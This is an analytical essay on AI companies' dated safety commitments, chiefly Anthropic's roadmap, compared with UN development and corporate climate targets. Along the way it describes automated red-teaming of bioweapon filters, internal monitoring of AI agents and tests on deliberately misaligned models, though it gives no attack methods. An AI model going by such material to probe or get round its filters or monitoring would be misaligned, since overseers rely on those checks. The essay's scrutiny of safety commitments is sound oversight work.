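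But Anthropic also renamed the project "inference verification" nineteen days after the deadline. It explained that its aim had been high assurance that nobody had tampered with the outputs, and that "provable" suggested too narrow a method. That is sensible, because a security team should care more about whether a check works than whether it is a proof. Still, the company had promised to sign outputs "reliably, provably", and high assurance is a weaker standard. The prototype may well meet both standards, but Anthropic gives too little detail in the log to tell. Confusingly, it concluded that it had "broadly achieved the second goal in full".

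Anthropic still uses the old name, "provable inference", near the end of the roadmap, and its *Frontier Red Team* page lists a research post with the term in the title. It therefore seems unlikely that the company was trying to hide a change of standard.

### The goals Anthropic met early

Anthropic's policy roadmap was due on 1 July. Digital Applied's *Anthropic's AI Policy Blueprint* (2026) gives its publication date as 10 June, three weeks early. Anthropic logged the goal as complete on 8 July, so someone who relied on the log would think the roadmap was a week late.

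Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes that governments require the largest AI developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and engage independent evaluators. It also sets out ways for governments to block dangerous models. The launch page, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes the framework as "a roadmap for governing increasingly capable systems".

The framework doesn't quite match the goal. Anthropic had promised proposals for managing AI risks globally, but it wrote the framework mainly for the US federal government. Anthropic had also described a "regulatory ladder" of requirements that would rise with the risk. The framework allows for stricter rules later, but for now it mostly applies one set of obligations to every company it covers. Anthropic still met the goal because it had promised only to develop and share some ambitious proposals,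 but almost any serious policy paper would have met that goal.

The goal for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, was much better written. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding ways around the filters that stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. In February it promised to develop an internal method at least as good as all these outsiders together. It said it would judge success by whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed.

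Anthropic finished on 6 October, almost three months early. It compared an automated system with bounties that ran between April and September, on the same eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the bounties.

Such a lopsided result is hard to dismiss, even though Anthropic ran the contest, judged it and has yet to publish a full account. But the comparison differs a little from the one Anthropic promised. A crowd may find many different weaknesses, and comparing the system with the best entry for each question doesn't show whether the system would find as many. The contest also covered only filters for biological weapons, while the goal included chemical weapons.

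This alone did not achieve the outcome people want, because Anthropic also has to fix the weaknesses its system finds and keep its filters switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a large case in which they were off.

### The retired goal on Claude's Constitution

Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's public account of the character and principles it wants its models to have. The company promised to keep the public text up to date and to check a sample of its training data for serious conflicts with the constitution. It also promised to assess how its models behave, partly with interpretability methods, which examine what happens inside a model, and to "thoroughly red-team" its own arguments that the models were aligned. All of this was due on 1 October.

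In July Anthropic reworded the first part. It had promised to update the public text within 90 days of a relevant internal change, but the 90 days now begin when it deploys a model trained on the changed text. If the company revised the Constitution on 1 March and deployed the first model trained on the revision on 1 July, it would have to publish the revision by 30 May under the old wording and by 29 September under the new wording.

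The new rule is clearly looser, so this was a redefinition, though Anthropic made it openly. Anthropic called it a clarification, and there is a case for that, since a text that no deployed model has been trained on could mislead readers.

By October Anthropic had done most of the work. It had kept the Constitution public and current, made it a core measure in its alignment tests, and included interpretability evidence in all its recent system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. It had also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though "not as extensively as we had intended". This shortfall is slightly surprising, because in February Anthropic had been highly confident about the parts of the assessments that did not involve interpretability and only moderately confident about those that did.

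The check on training data also fell short of the plan. Anthropic ran it, found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching, and stopped running it routinely. A later repeat again found nothing. It is reasonable to drop a check that isn't useful, but these results don't show whether the data had no problems or the check couldn't detect them. The check looked only for egregious conflicts that Claude could notice. Anthropic could have tested it by planting conflicts in the sample, but doesn't mention doing so.

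On 19 October, eighteen days after the deadline, Anthropic retired the goal without saying whether the company had met it. Anthropic could have accurately said that it had partly missed the goal, and this would not have been very embarrassing.

The retirement leaves the roadmap with no dated goal for alignment, one of its four main areas. Anthropic keeps the reworded 90-day rule and says it will publish more after considering which goals would be most effective. The gap comes at an awkward time, because the company thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027 and still lists "systematic alignment audits" among what it expects to have in place by then.

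### Dates as a forcing function

Anthropic hopes its public goals will act as a "forcing function" that makes people do work they would otherwise put off. Large safety projects need help from many departments with different managers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that this work sometimes requires sacrifices and can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". A security team that needs engineers from another department can point to a deadline everyone in the company knows about. Managers then have to help or explain in public why the company missed it.

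Anthropic says its earlier policy had this effect on its Level 3 safeguards, but at that time a missing safeguard could block a release. If it misses a date on the roadmap, it only has to write an awkward entry in the log. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, doubts that the pressure survives this change. He thinks the old levels mattered because they constrained the company, which had to do expensive work or admit that it hadn't. Under the roadmap, Anthropic still has to admit when it misses a goal, but it has little obligation to do the work.

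The six-week delay that Johnson reported in November probably creates stronger pressure, because the company is holding back a product and may extend the delay if the safety work goes too slowly.

The limited evidence so far suggests that deadlines influenced when teams finished, or at least when they said they had. Four of the seven closed goals ended within three days of the deadline in force at the time, and Anthropic gives 30 September, the deadline itself, as the completion date for both prototypes. This doesn't show that the work would have gone undone without deadlines, since Anthropic chose goals it already wanted to achieve.

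The clearest conflict between a deadline and other work involved the secure research prototype, and Anthropic prioritized the other work over the deadline. Anthropic says that work served another safety goal rather than a product. Because the prototype had a deadline, the company did at least have to explain its choice publicly.

Anthropic's May decision on data retention is a more direct test of the theory. Many customers have "zero data retention" arrangements, under which Anthropic doesn't keep their data. This protects their privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. After finishing its internal report, the company could either set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. It decided not to set one, explaining that it was already starting a major project and that other internal processes would provide enough pressure.

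Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September 2026, announced a system that detects misuse while storing data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Anthropic had developed the system with more than 100 customers, so a public date was evidently not necessary to start the project.

However, the company said only that it would introduce the system in phases, starting "later this fall". Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two of Anthropic's recent models, with no data retention. In the same announcement, Anthropic says that thefts of customers' credentials are hard to detect without monitoring. With a deadline, outsiders would have known how long this gap might last. By the company's own reasoning, dates are most useful when safety work conflicts with commercial interests, and asking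 customers to give up some privacy is a good example. The May decision therefore seems mistaken to me, even though the project made progress.

Anthropic's forecasts probably explain some of the other dates. Three of the original goals were due on 1 January 2027, just before the company thinks automated research will become plausible. Its scaling policy also includes versions of two of these goals, on red-teaming and internal monitoring, among the measures it plans to have in place when a model can automate research. The dates therefore require the company to start preparing before a model reaches that capability. But its broadest security goal isn't due until July 2027, which could be several months too late.

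### A public log and a private judge

The log is most useful for telling an innocent change from a suspicious one. For twelve weeks, Anthropic's list of goals gave 15 September as the deadline for the secure research prototype, and then the company changed it to 30 September. The change corrected a typing error and was not a second postponement, since the company had already logged the 30 September date on 5 May. Outsiders can also check the archived dates for the policy, Constitution and red-teaming goals against those that thezvi copied when the roadmap was new, and they match.

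This is a better record than the United Nations keeps for its expired targets, which remain on the list with their old dates. It also makes it harder to delete a goal unnoticed. xAI dropped its numerical limit on lying from a new version of its framework without mentioning the earlier limit. Anthropic publicly retired its Constitution goal and kept both earlier versions available.

Anthropic added two areas to its July 2027 security goal, but the archive has no earlier version of that goal. This matters because Anthropic promised to achieve "a strong majority" of the improvements on its list, without defining the term. If the list grows, the company could finish more of the easy items and fewer of the hard ones. The log can lag behind events. Anthropic made five of its twelve entries on 19 October, so for more than two weeks readers saw expired goals with no verdict.

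The bigger weakness is that Anthropic grades its own progress. It says it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. Each time it loosened or dropped a goal, it gave another reason, such as a better use of staff or a check that found nothing. These reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't tell whether the company would have changed its plans if the work had gone well.

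Redactions make this harder. Anthropic withholds parts of the roadmap to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. Security goals need some secrecy, but the public page has only a general note about redactions, so readers don't know which goals have missing details. All full-time employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the complete version. That may help the goals work as a forcing function inside the company, but it doesn't let the public check the grades.

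Outside reviewers can catch mistakes that self-grading misses. When METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, it found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative answer. METR (2026) also wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the section's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. Anthropic itself wrote that "self-assessment is not enough" in the framework that fulfilled its policy goal.

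Risk reports could subject the roadmap to this kind of review, because the scaling policy requires Anthropic to use them to discuss changes to the roadmap and any missed goals. In February, Anthropic gave these topics less than a page, which was reasonable because the roadmap was only days old. Anthropic published its August *Risk Report* (2026) before the Constitution goal was due, so it should say in the next report, due by February 2027, whether it missed that goal.

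Anthropic also gave a Claude model access to internal documents and asked it whether a draft of the August report left anything out, according to The Next Web. The model judged the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but objected that the company had completely redacted an especially informative incident. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the criticism, but a company's own model is hardly an independent judge.

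### The next deadlines

The next goal is due on 15 December 2026. Anthropic has promised a proposal on how governments can support "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. The proposal is supposed to cover who pays these evaluators, what they can see and how they stay independent. As of 5 December, Anthropic does not appear to have published it.

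Anthropic has been gaining relevant experience with outside evaluators. In September, it acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for evaluators' access and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. By 15 October, Anthropic had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

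In his November essay, Amodei outlined possible legislation on embedded evaluators and the pace of AI development, the subjects of the two pending policy goals. Anthropic might count the essay towards those goals, but Amodei called it "an early outline", and the December goal requires a proposal with specific answers on funding, access and independence.

The January policy goal will be almost impossible to miss, because Anthropic promised either to publish a proposal on the pace of AI development or to explain why it hadn't. The two goals due on 1 January are harder to judge. In one headline, Anthropic promises "fully automated" attack investigations, but in the text below, it allows "minimal" human involvement and begins with only some products. For internal monitoring, it promises in the headline only to move "toward" an "eyes on everything" state, but elsewhere on the page it expects to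 achieve one. Anthropic could therefore take a few steps and claim success under the headline while falling well short of the plan.

Anthropic hopes other developers will publish similar goals. In March 2026, Williams and Freund expressed the same hope and did not name any company that had done so, though others may have started since. OpenAI had earlier made dated promises on alignment research, and xAI on updating a draft framework, but these were separate pledges rather than part of a regularly updated list.

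## What the development and AI cases share and where the comparison fails

Governments and AI companies have both changed dated promises. The table compares the main cases. Timing is relative to the deadline or, where a promise had no calendar date, to the event used in place of one.

| Case | What changed | When | Who decided | Where they announced it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger, due 2015 | Number became proportion; baseline became 1990 | 14–15 years before | Governments, then UN officials | In the new targets, without mentioning the older pledge | Narrowly missed |
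| Hunger count | Method behind the indicator | 3 years before | FAO | In a published explanation | A rising trend became a falling one |
| Extreme poverty, due 2015 | Baseline and population counted | Years before | UN officials | Baseline in the target, population in progress reports | Met |
| Child deaths, due 2015 | Baseline | 14 years before | UN officials | In the 2001 list, without noting the governments' own baseline | Missed, with faster progress in most poor countries |
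| Safe water, due 2015 | Type of source stood in for safety | From the start | UN agencies | In the indicator | Declared met five years early |
| Slums, due 2020 | Nothing | – | – | – | Met ten years early while slums grew |
| Vaccination and enrolment | Nothing, but officials and schools over-reported | – | – | – | Surveys found smaller gains |
| Marine reserves, due 2020 | Date and size | 2 years after | Parties to the biodiversity convention | In a new framework; the UN goals keep the old target | A harder target, due 2030 |
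| Road deaths, due 2020 | Date and baseline | 4 months before | UN General Assembly | In a new "decade of action" | A similar target, due 2030 |
| Progress towards 2030 | Wording of the headline figure | 5 years before | UN officials | In the headline | Progress appeared to double |
| Seoul frameworks, due February 2025 | Nothing | – | – | – | 10 of 16 published something, 7 with thresholds |
| xAI's limit on lying | Test changed, limit removed | After two models exceeded it | xAI | Test in model documents; removal unannounced | No numerical limit |
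| Anthropic's three-month tests | Interval | After one round ran three days late | Anthropic | Changelog and web page | Tests every six months |
| Anthropic's Level 4 definition | Retired | Weeks before the first Level 3 release | Anthropic | Changelog | The release went ahead |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Conditions | Before it fell due | Anthropic | New policy | A voluntary six-week delay |
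| OpenAI's computing pledge | Purpose widened from alignment to safety | 3 years before | OpenAI | Presented as the original promise | Alignment goal still due in July 2027 |
| Anthropic's research prototype | Date | 10 days before | Anthropic | Public log | "Broadly achieved" |
| Anthropic's Constitution goal | Retired | 18 days after | Anthropic | Public log | No dated alignment goal |

### Patterns and exceptions

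In all seven AI cases where something changed, the company that made the promise decided on the change alone. Governments could change a UN target only by acting together, as they did when they gave themselves another ten years to halve road deaths, so a country that wanted easier terms had to persuade the others.

Most changes came before the deadline, but that is only partly reassuring, because by then everyone may already be able to see which version looks better, as they could when FAO revised its hunger count. Corporate climate targets are a useful check on this pattern because there are so many of them. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) covers the targets of 2,986 American companies from 2000 to 2024. Of the companies that had announced an emissions target, 83 percent had revised one before it fell due. *Evolving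 Practices of Corporate Carbon Target Management* (Callery and Kim, 2023) found that roughly half of active carbon targets change before the target year, and that emissions are higher afterwards on average.

Nearly every change in the table made a target easier. Marine reserves and the AIDS treatment target that the UN raised in 2011 are exceptions. Loosening may be less common in general. In Aldy and colleagues' data, 42 percent of companies' revisions lowered their ambition, 15 percent raised it and 44 percent left it the same.

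But those figures measure ambition by the size of the promised cut and ignore how long the company has to make it. Suppose a company replaces a 20 percent cut in five years with a 30 percent cut in ten. The new target sounds tougher, but it requires a cut of 3 percentage points a year instead of 4. Callery and Kim (2025) call this kind of change deceptive in *Set & Done?*. They studied 546 companies, according to Fordham University, where Kim teaches. Such changes were most likely at companies that were struggling to meet an ambitious target or replacing a small target with a larger one. They were less likely when the press had covered controversies over a company's emissions.

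Governments and companies have delivered outputs more reliably than outcomes. Most Seoul signatories published a document, and three of the four roadmap goals that Anthropic met on time required only a document or a decision. Governments missed their outcome targets for child deaths, maternal deaths and hunger. The exceptions are extreme poverty, where governments met an outcome target, though much of the progress came before the target existed, and vaccination, where they delivered only about half of the output they claimed.

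Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, found a similar split among companies that promised net zero emissions, usually by 2050. They compared how these companies and similar ones that had not yet made the promise changed over the next few years. The companies that had promised got better at the more demanding kinds of climate planning, such as preparing for different climate scenarios. Their emissions may also have fallen slightly more, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no difference. But the better planning often began shortly before the promise, so the promise may only have formalized a change already under way.

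Missed targets also tend to go unreported. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) covers 1,041 companies with emissions targets due in 2020. About 61 percent met their targets, 9 percent missed them, and 31 percent never disclosed the result. Of the undisclosed results that could be worked out from a company's emissions, 63 percent were misses. If that share held for all the undisclosed results, about 28 percent of the companies missed their targets, three times the share known to have missed them. *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) gives the example of the airline Finnair, which by 2020 had dropped its target for that year from its financial statements and set new ones for 2025 and 2045.

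xAI's limit on lying disappeared in much the same way, unlike the UN's expired targets and Anthropic's retired goals.

### Competition between companies

Two lessons from development might apply to AI. The first is that people often loosen or game targets that others use to judge them. The second is that a target can sustain work that people already favour, as the Millennium Development Goals plausibly did for child survival.

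Competition makes the warning stronger. Governments shared the UN goals, and Egypt lost nothing if Senegal saved more children. An AI company that spends six months on safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic cited its rivals' behaviour as a main reason for dropping its general promise to pause. A company that keeps the Seoul pledge can't count on its competitors to do the same. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

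Corporate climate targets are a closer comparison than the UN goals because those companies, like AI companies, compete with each other. Jiang and colleagues found that companies gained friendlier press coverage and better environmental ratings when they announced a target. They found no significant fall in share price, coverage or ratings when companies missed one. An AI company that signs a pledge at a summit may well face the same incentives.

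Holding back a finished model is probably harder than making the easier carbon cuts, because saving energy also saves money. But Anthropic's shares rose when it delayed a model in November, so investors don't always punish caution. Competition may even help with promises that demand little, because no large company wants to be the only one without a safety framework.

### Risk that grows with the models

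If governments halve hunger a year late, people suffer roughly one more year of the same harm. A late AI safeguard may arrive after the model it was meant for, which is why most frontier safety frameworks tie safeguards to a model's capabilities rather than to dates.

Climate change is somewhere in between. Dietz and Hastreiter point out that warming depends on total emissions over time, so a company that puts off its cuts does more damage even if it reaches net zero on schedule.

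Experience with development targets is largely irrelevant to choosing the date for an AI safeguard, because that choice depends on guessing when a dangerous ability will arrive. The guess may get harder. Anthropic expects that automated research could speed up AI development so much that safety measures can't keep up, and warns that "speed itself could become an important risk factor". The warning about loosened targets still applies, because a company can rewrite a capability trigger as easily as a date.

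### Months instead of fifteen years

The Millennium targets gave governments about 15 years, while the Seoul pledge gave companies less than nine months. The slow improvement in child survival is a poor guide to such a short period, and research on government agencies is more useful. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, found that deadlines speed up American agencies only modestly. Agencies with a deadline were also more likely to issue interim rules, which skip the usual step of asking for public comment first.

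Haste can also make decisions less safe. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examines the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new drugs, for which Congress first set deadlines in 1992. The agency now has six months to review the most important drugs and ten months for most others. Its approvals clustered just before the deadline, and the drugs it approved then were more likely to need severe safety warnings or to leave the market.

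The paper's explanation is that everyone can see a missed deadline immediately, while the harm from a poor decision emerges slowly, if at all. Difficult applications probably take longest anyway, so the deadline may not account for the whole difference. But AI companies face the same pressure. Six published their frameworks in the month of the Seoul deadline, and Anthropic said its three-month interval had prioritized frequent tests over thorough ones.

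Short horizons therefore strengthen the case that a date can bring work forward, but they add a risk of rushed work that the Millennium goals hardly raised. Both effects should be milder for most AI pledges than for drug reviews. Carpenter and colleagues define a deadline as a target time with a penalty for missing it, and most AI safety dates don't meet that definition. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's stated penalty for missing a roadmap goal is that it would "reflect poorly" on the company.

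### Control over the result

No government controls global poverty, so a missed target is weak evidence about any one government's effort. A company decides whether to publish a document or run a test, so it has few excuses for failing to do so. The long record of missed development outcomes is therefore mostly irrelevant to AI pledges about outputs like these. Companies also have more control over their own emissions than governments have over the state of the world, which may help explain why most companies met their 2020 climate targets while governments fully achieved none of the 21 Sustainable Development targets due that year.

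But a company that controls its outputs also has more control over what counts, so on this point the warning from development is stronger for AI. Aldy and colleagues note that a company's emissions can fall because it bought or sold businesses, or because the local electricity supply became cleaner. xAI similarly limited its first draft framework to models it had not yet begun to develop.

A company has less control over whether it keeps a pledge when it promises an outcome. OpenAI could decide how many chips to give its alignment researchers, but not whether they would solve alignment in four years, so that goal had more in common with halving hunger than with publishing a framework. That doesn't make such goals useless. Dietz and Hastreiter tested whether companies cut their emissions more when their net zero targets also covered emissions from suppliers and customers, which companies don't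 directly control. Including those emissions could be a sign of greater ambition. The estimated cuts were slightly larger, but the difference was generally not statistically significant.

### Who holds the evidence

Household surveys exposed the inflated vaccination and enrolment figures, but AI safety has no comparable check. Outsiders can repeat some tests on a released model, but they can't count the chips a company gives to alignment research or see which employees can copy a model's weights.

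Companies have mostly not promised to supply this evidence either. Wang and colleagues note that only one of the eight White House commitments was about public reporting. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting model weights, which could mean that their security was poor or only that they published nothing about it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI judge the published frameworks too vague for outsiders to determine whether companies have kept their commitments. Anthropic promises to argue that its releases are acceptable, but thezvi objects that "they decide what is a good argument."

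This difference strengthens the warning about gaming more than any other difference does. The AI cases include several redefinitions but no proven false reporting on the scale of the vaccination figures, perhaps only because nobody was in a position to catch it. Employees could catch some of it. In March 2026 Anthropic published a policy that gives staff more ways to report possible violations of its scaling policy, including informal inquiries.

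Relying on companies' own disclosures also penalises candid companies. Of the 88 companies that Jiang and colleagues found had missed their climate targets, the press covered only three, all of which had admitted it in their own reports. Two of them, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, saw their shares fall by 4 to 6 percent relative to expectations around the time of the articles. Two cases are weak evidence that admitting a miss lowers a company's share price, but the companies that kept quiet got no bad press at all. Anthropic accounts for five of the eight AI cases in the table, probably because it publishes its changes and not because it breaks more promises than its competitors.

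### Hand-picked cases and a missing comparison

The 18 cases are not a representative sample. Researchers and journalists mostly write about targets that were missed, gamed or changed, so promises that companies kept are probably under-represented. The cases also overlap. Officials chose 1990 as the baseline for hunger, poverty and child deaths in one document, and a single company made five of the AI decisions. These problems make the table unsuitable for calculating how often AI companies loosen their pledges. The climate data give a rate for a much larger group of companies, but for a different kind of promise.

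Nobody appears to have run a controlled comparison of dated and undated AI safety pledges, so the effect of the date itself is largely guesswork. The climate researchers compare companies that have targets with companies that don't, which doesn't isolate the effect of a date either. Those two groups also differ from the start, since Dietz and Hastreiter found that companies with stronger climate management were more likely to promise net zero. Matching similar companies can't remove unmeasured differences between them.

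Aldy and colleagues compared emissions at 257 American industrial sites between 2011 and 2023, before and after each site's owner set a target. Emissions were 0.2 percent lower with a target, but the margin of error was about 7 percent either way. The result is compatible with a worthwhile cut, no effect or an increase.

The closest thing to a test of whether public dates matter in AI is a pair of projects at Anthropic. The secure research prototype had a public date, and the company postponed it by four and a half months. The work on data retention had no public date after May, and it went ahead. This is slight evidence against the importance of dates, but Anthropic chose which project would have one, and Anthropic said the data project already had enough internal pressure. A company with twenty safety goals could learn more by defining them all in advance, giving public dates to ten chosen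 at random, and letting an outsider judge which goals it finished first. With twenty goals, it could detect only a large effect, but the result would still be better evidence than anyone has now.

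## How to write a dated AI safety commitment

AI companies keep setting dates for safety work, and the cases so far show which missing details caused arguments. A few more lines in the original commitments would have prevented many of those arguments.

### Rules drawn from the cases

A commitment should state its baseline and the total behind any percentage. When governments promised in 2000 to halve the proportion of hungry people, they gave no baseline year, so officials were free to choose one that made the target easier to meet. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment without saying how many chips that was.

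Anthropic's July 2027 security goal still lacks a fixed denominator, because the list of improvements behind it can grow. Suppose a company finishes 24 of the 40 items on a list, or 60 percent. If it then adds 20 easy items and finishes those too, it reaches 44 out of 60, or 73 percent, without doing any more of the original work. Nothing suggests that the areas Anthropic added in October are easy, but a promise to finish, say, 30 of the 40 items on the list as it stood on a stated date would remove the doubt. If the list is too sensitive to publish, the company can leave a copy with an outsider.

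A company that promises an output should also promise evidence of what the output achieves. UN agencies declared the safe water target met before anyone had tested much of the water. If the Seoul pledge had required each company to apply its framework to one existing model and publish the result, xAI's draft would have failed, because it gave a limit as "X%" and nobody can test a model against a placeholder. Anthropic's red-teaming goal was better because the company promised both to build a tool and to compare it with the outsiders the tool was meant to match.

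The promise should name a person or body outside the company to decide whether the company kept it. When OpenAI called its own rule on safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex ambiguous, the critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the rule was clear. As Gallagher points out, no independent body could settle the question before the model was released. The judge needs to see the unredacted evidence and shouldn't depend on the company for future work. Gavi lost money because it paid governments based on their own vaccination reports.

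The easiest of these rules to follow is to keep the old wording next to the new, with a date and a reason for each change. Anthropic does this for its roadmap, but xAI did not when it removed its limit on lying. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that some commitments have weakened over time, and that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

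It also matters who may move the date. California and New York both require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) lets the developer set the other schedule as long as it tells the state, while the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended the state's RAISE Act, requires the state's agreement. New York's version is much better and only a few words longer.

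A promise should also list the acceptable grounds for changing it and prohibit loosening from well before the deadline. Anthropic dropped its promise to define Level 4 less than eight weeks before it released its first Level 3 model. A rule against loosening in the last three months would have forced it to define Level 4 or admit a miss. Tightening can be allowed at any time. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice recommended something similar for the code itself. In a statement reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), they proposed regular reviews, such as every two years, with emergency changes only in rare cases.

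When the date arrives, the judge should announce within a few weeks whether the company met, partly met or missed the goal. Anthropic's goal on Claude's Constitution never got such a verdict. The commitment should define these grades in advance. FAO described a 45 percent cut in hunger as broadly achieving a target of 50 percent. If "partly met" had been defined as at least half of the promised change, FAO could have called the target partly met, which would have been accurate and still fairly flattering. A company may retire a goal only after the judge has given a verdict.

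All this takes effort, which is another reason to follow the UN statisticians' advice to set fewer targets with clear numbers.

### By this date or before this capability

Most frontier safety frameworks require a safeguard when a model reaches a certain capability, while the goals on Anthropic's roadmap have deadlines. A company can combine the two by promising to have a safeguard in place by a stated date or before it uses a model with a stated capability, whichever comes first.

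Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a company promises to monitor everything its AI agents do on its internal systems, starting no later than 1 January 2028. It picks that deadline because it doesn't expect to have a model that can automate AI research until March 2028. Progress is faster than expected, and a model reaches that capability on 1 July 2027. The company can then use the model without monitoring for six months and still keep its promise.

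Under the combined clause, the monitoring is due on 1 July. It isn't ready, so the company can't run the model yet. If the company moves more engineers to the project and finishes on 1 October, it loses three months of use, but the model never runs unmonitored. The clause ensures that the company bears the loss from a delay, though it doesn't by itself make the monitoring ready any sooner.

The due date of the safeguard depends on the wording and on when the model arrives:

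| When the model reaches the capability | Date alone | Capability alone | Whichever comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2028, six months too late | 1 July 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| 1 July 2029 | 1 January 2028 | 1 July 2029 | 1 January 2028 |
| The company never concludes that it has | 1 January 2028 | Never | 1 January 2028 |

The last row may be the most important. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's scaling policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Even so, a company gains much less from declaring that its systems lack a capability if the safeguard is due in January anyway.

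Lawmakers already write clauses like this for paperwork. In New York, large developers will have to renew a disclosure statement every two years, or when ownership of the model or the reported information changes, "whichever occurs earlier". Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework has become inadequate or that they aren't following it. Such clauses are harder to write for safeguards, because a company can fill in a form in a week but may need a year to build a monitoring system.

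The trigger therefore has to come early enough to leave time for the work. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test. The current model scores 50, scores rise by 3 points a month, and the safeguard takes eight months to build. The company has to start when the score reaches 80 − (8 × 3) = 56, which is two months away. If AI-assisted research doubles the pace to 6 points a month, the company has to start at 80 − (8 × 6) = 32, a score the model has already passed. Real capabilities don't rise this smoothly, so a company would need an extra margin. The date is useful because it gets the work started before anyone can measure how fast capabilities are rising.

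The EU code could help a company choose the date. Signatories have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and can use a range or probabilities. If the company in the example had estimated a 20 percent chance of having such a model by July 2027 and a 50 percent chance by March 2028, a January 2028 deadline would have had a 20 to 50 percent chance of being too late. A company should base its deadline on the early end of the forecast. According to the text quoted by METR, the code also requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories therefore have to define the next level in advance, much as Anthropic had promised to do for Level 4.

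The clause can still fail in two ways. If the company tests only once a quarter, a model could cross the threshold the day after a test and run unprotected for nearly three months, so the clause should require a test before the first internal use. Safeguards against theft should be due even earlier, before training produces a model worth stealing, because thieves can copy the weights as soon as they exist, even if the company holds the model back.

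### One roadmap goal, rewritten

The first goal for Anthropic's secure research prototype, an inventory and an analysis of costs and timelines due on 15 May 2026, is a good test of these rules. An illustrative rewrite would keep the task and the first date and add these lines:

| Added line | What it would have settled |
|---|---|
| "The inventory covers network isolation and physical security for the workflows listed on 2 April 2026." | Whether Anthropic could finish without focusing on physical security |
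| "For each control, we will estimate the cost and the time to install it. We will also run two workflows in the prototype and report how much they slow down." | Whether tests of lost productivity could replace the promised estimates |
| "A named outside reviewer will read the full inventory and publish a verdict." | Whether "broadly achieved" was a fair description |
| "The Long-Term Benefit Trust may postpone the date once, by up to six months, if the same staff would reduce risk more by working on another listed goal." | Whether the postponement in May was legitimate |
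| "The original wording and date will stay at the top of this entry." | Very little, since Anthropic already keeps an archive, though readers might have spotted the mistyped date sooner |
| "Within 14 days of the deadline, the reviewer will mark each part met, partly met or missed." | What the status was between 30 September and the log entry of 19 October |
| "The work is due earlier if we are about to use a model that can automate the work of a top research team." | Nothing yet, since Anthropic expects such a model in early 2027 at the soonest |

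The rewritten goal would probably have been rated "partly met", because cost estimates and physical security were missing. Anthropic does say it explored which systems would take longest to change, which might count towards the analysis of timelines.

The rewrite would probably have allowed the postponement, and it wouldn't have made anyone improve security. Its main benefit is that readers would know what Anthropic had left undone. That seems worth seven lines for a goal of stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, though seven lines would be excessive for a promise to publish a blog post.

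### What the laws require

A company can drop any of these lines later unless something outside the company holds it to them. Three sets of rules now cover frontier safety frameworks:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Underlying duties from 2 August 2025, with enforcement set for 2 August 2026 |
| Following the framework | Large developers must comply with their own framework | Same | Signatories must implement theirs and record any departure from it, with reasons |
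| Changing it | Review at least once a year; changes allowed at any time | Same | Reassess every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason for concern |
| Explaining a change | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Same | Keep a changelog saying how and why; give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None in the code itself |

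Companies don't have to sign the code, and can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act itself, as adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with those of California and New York.

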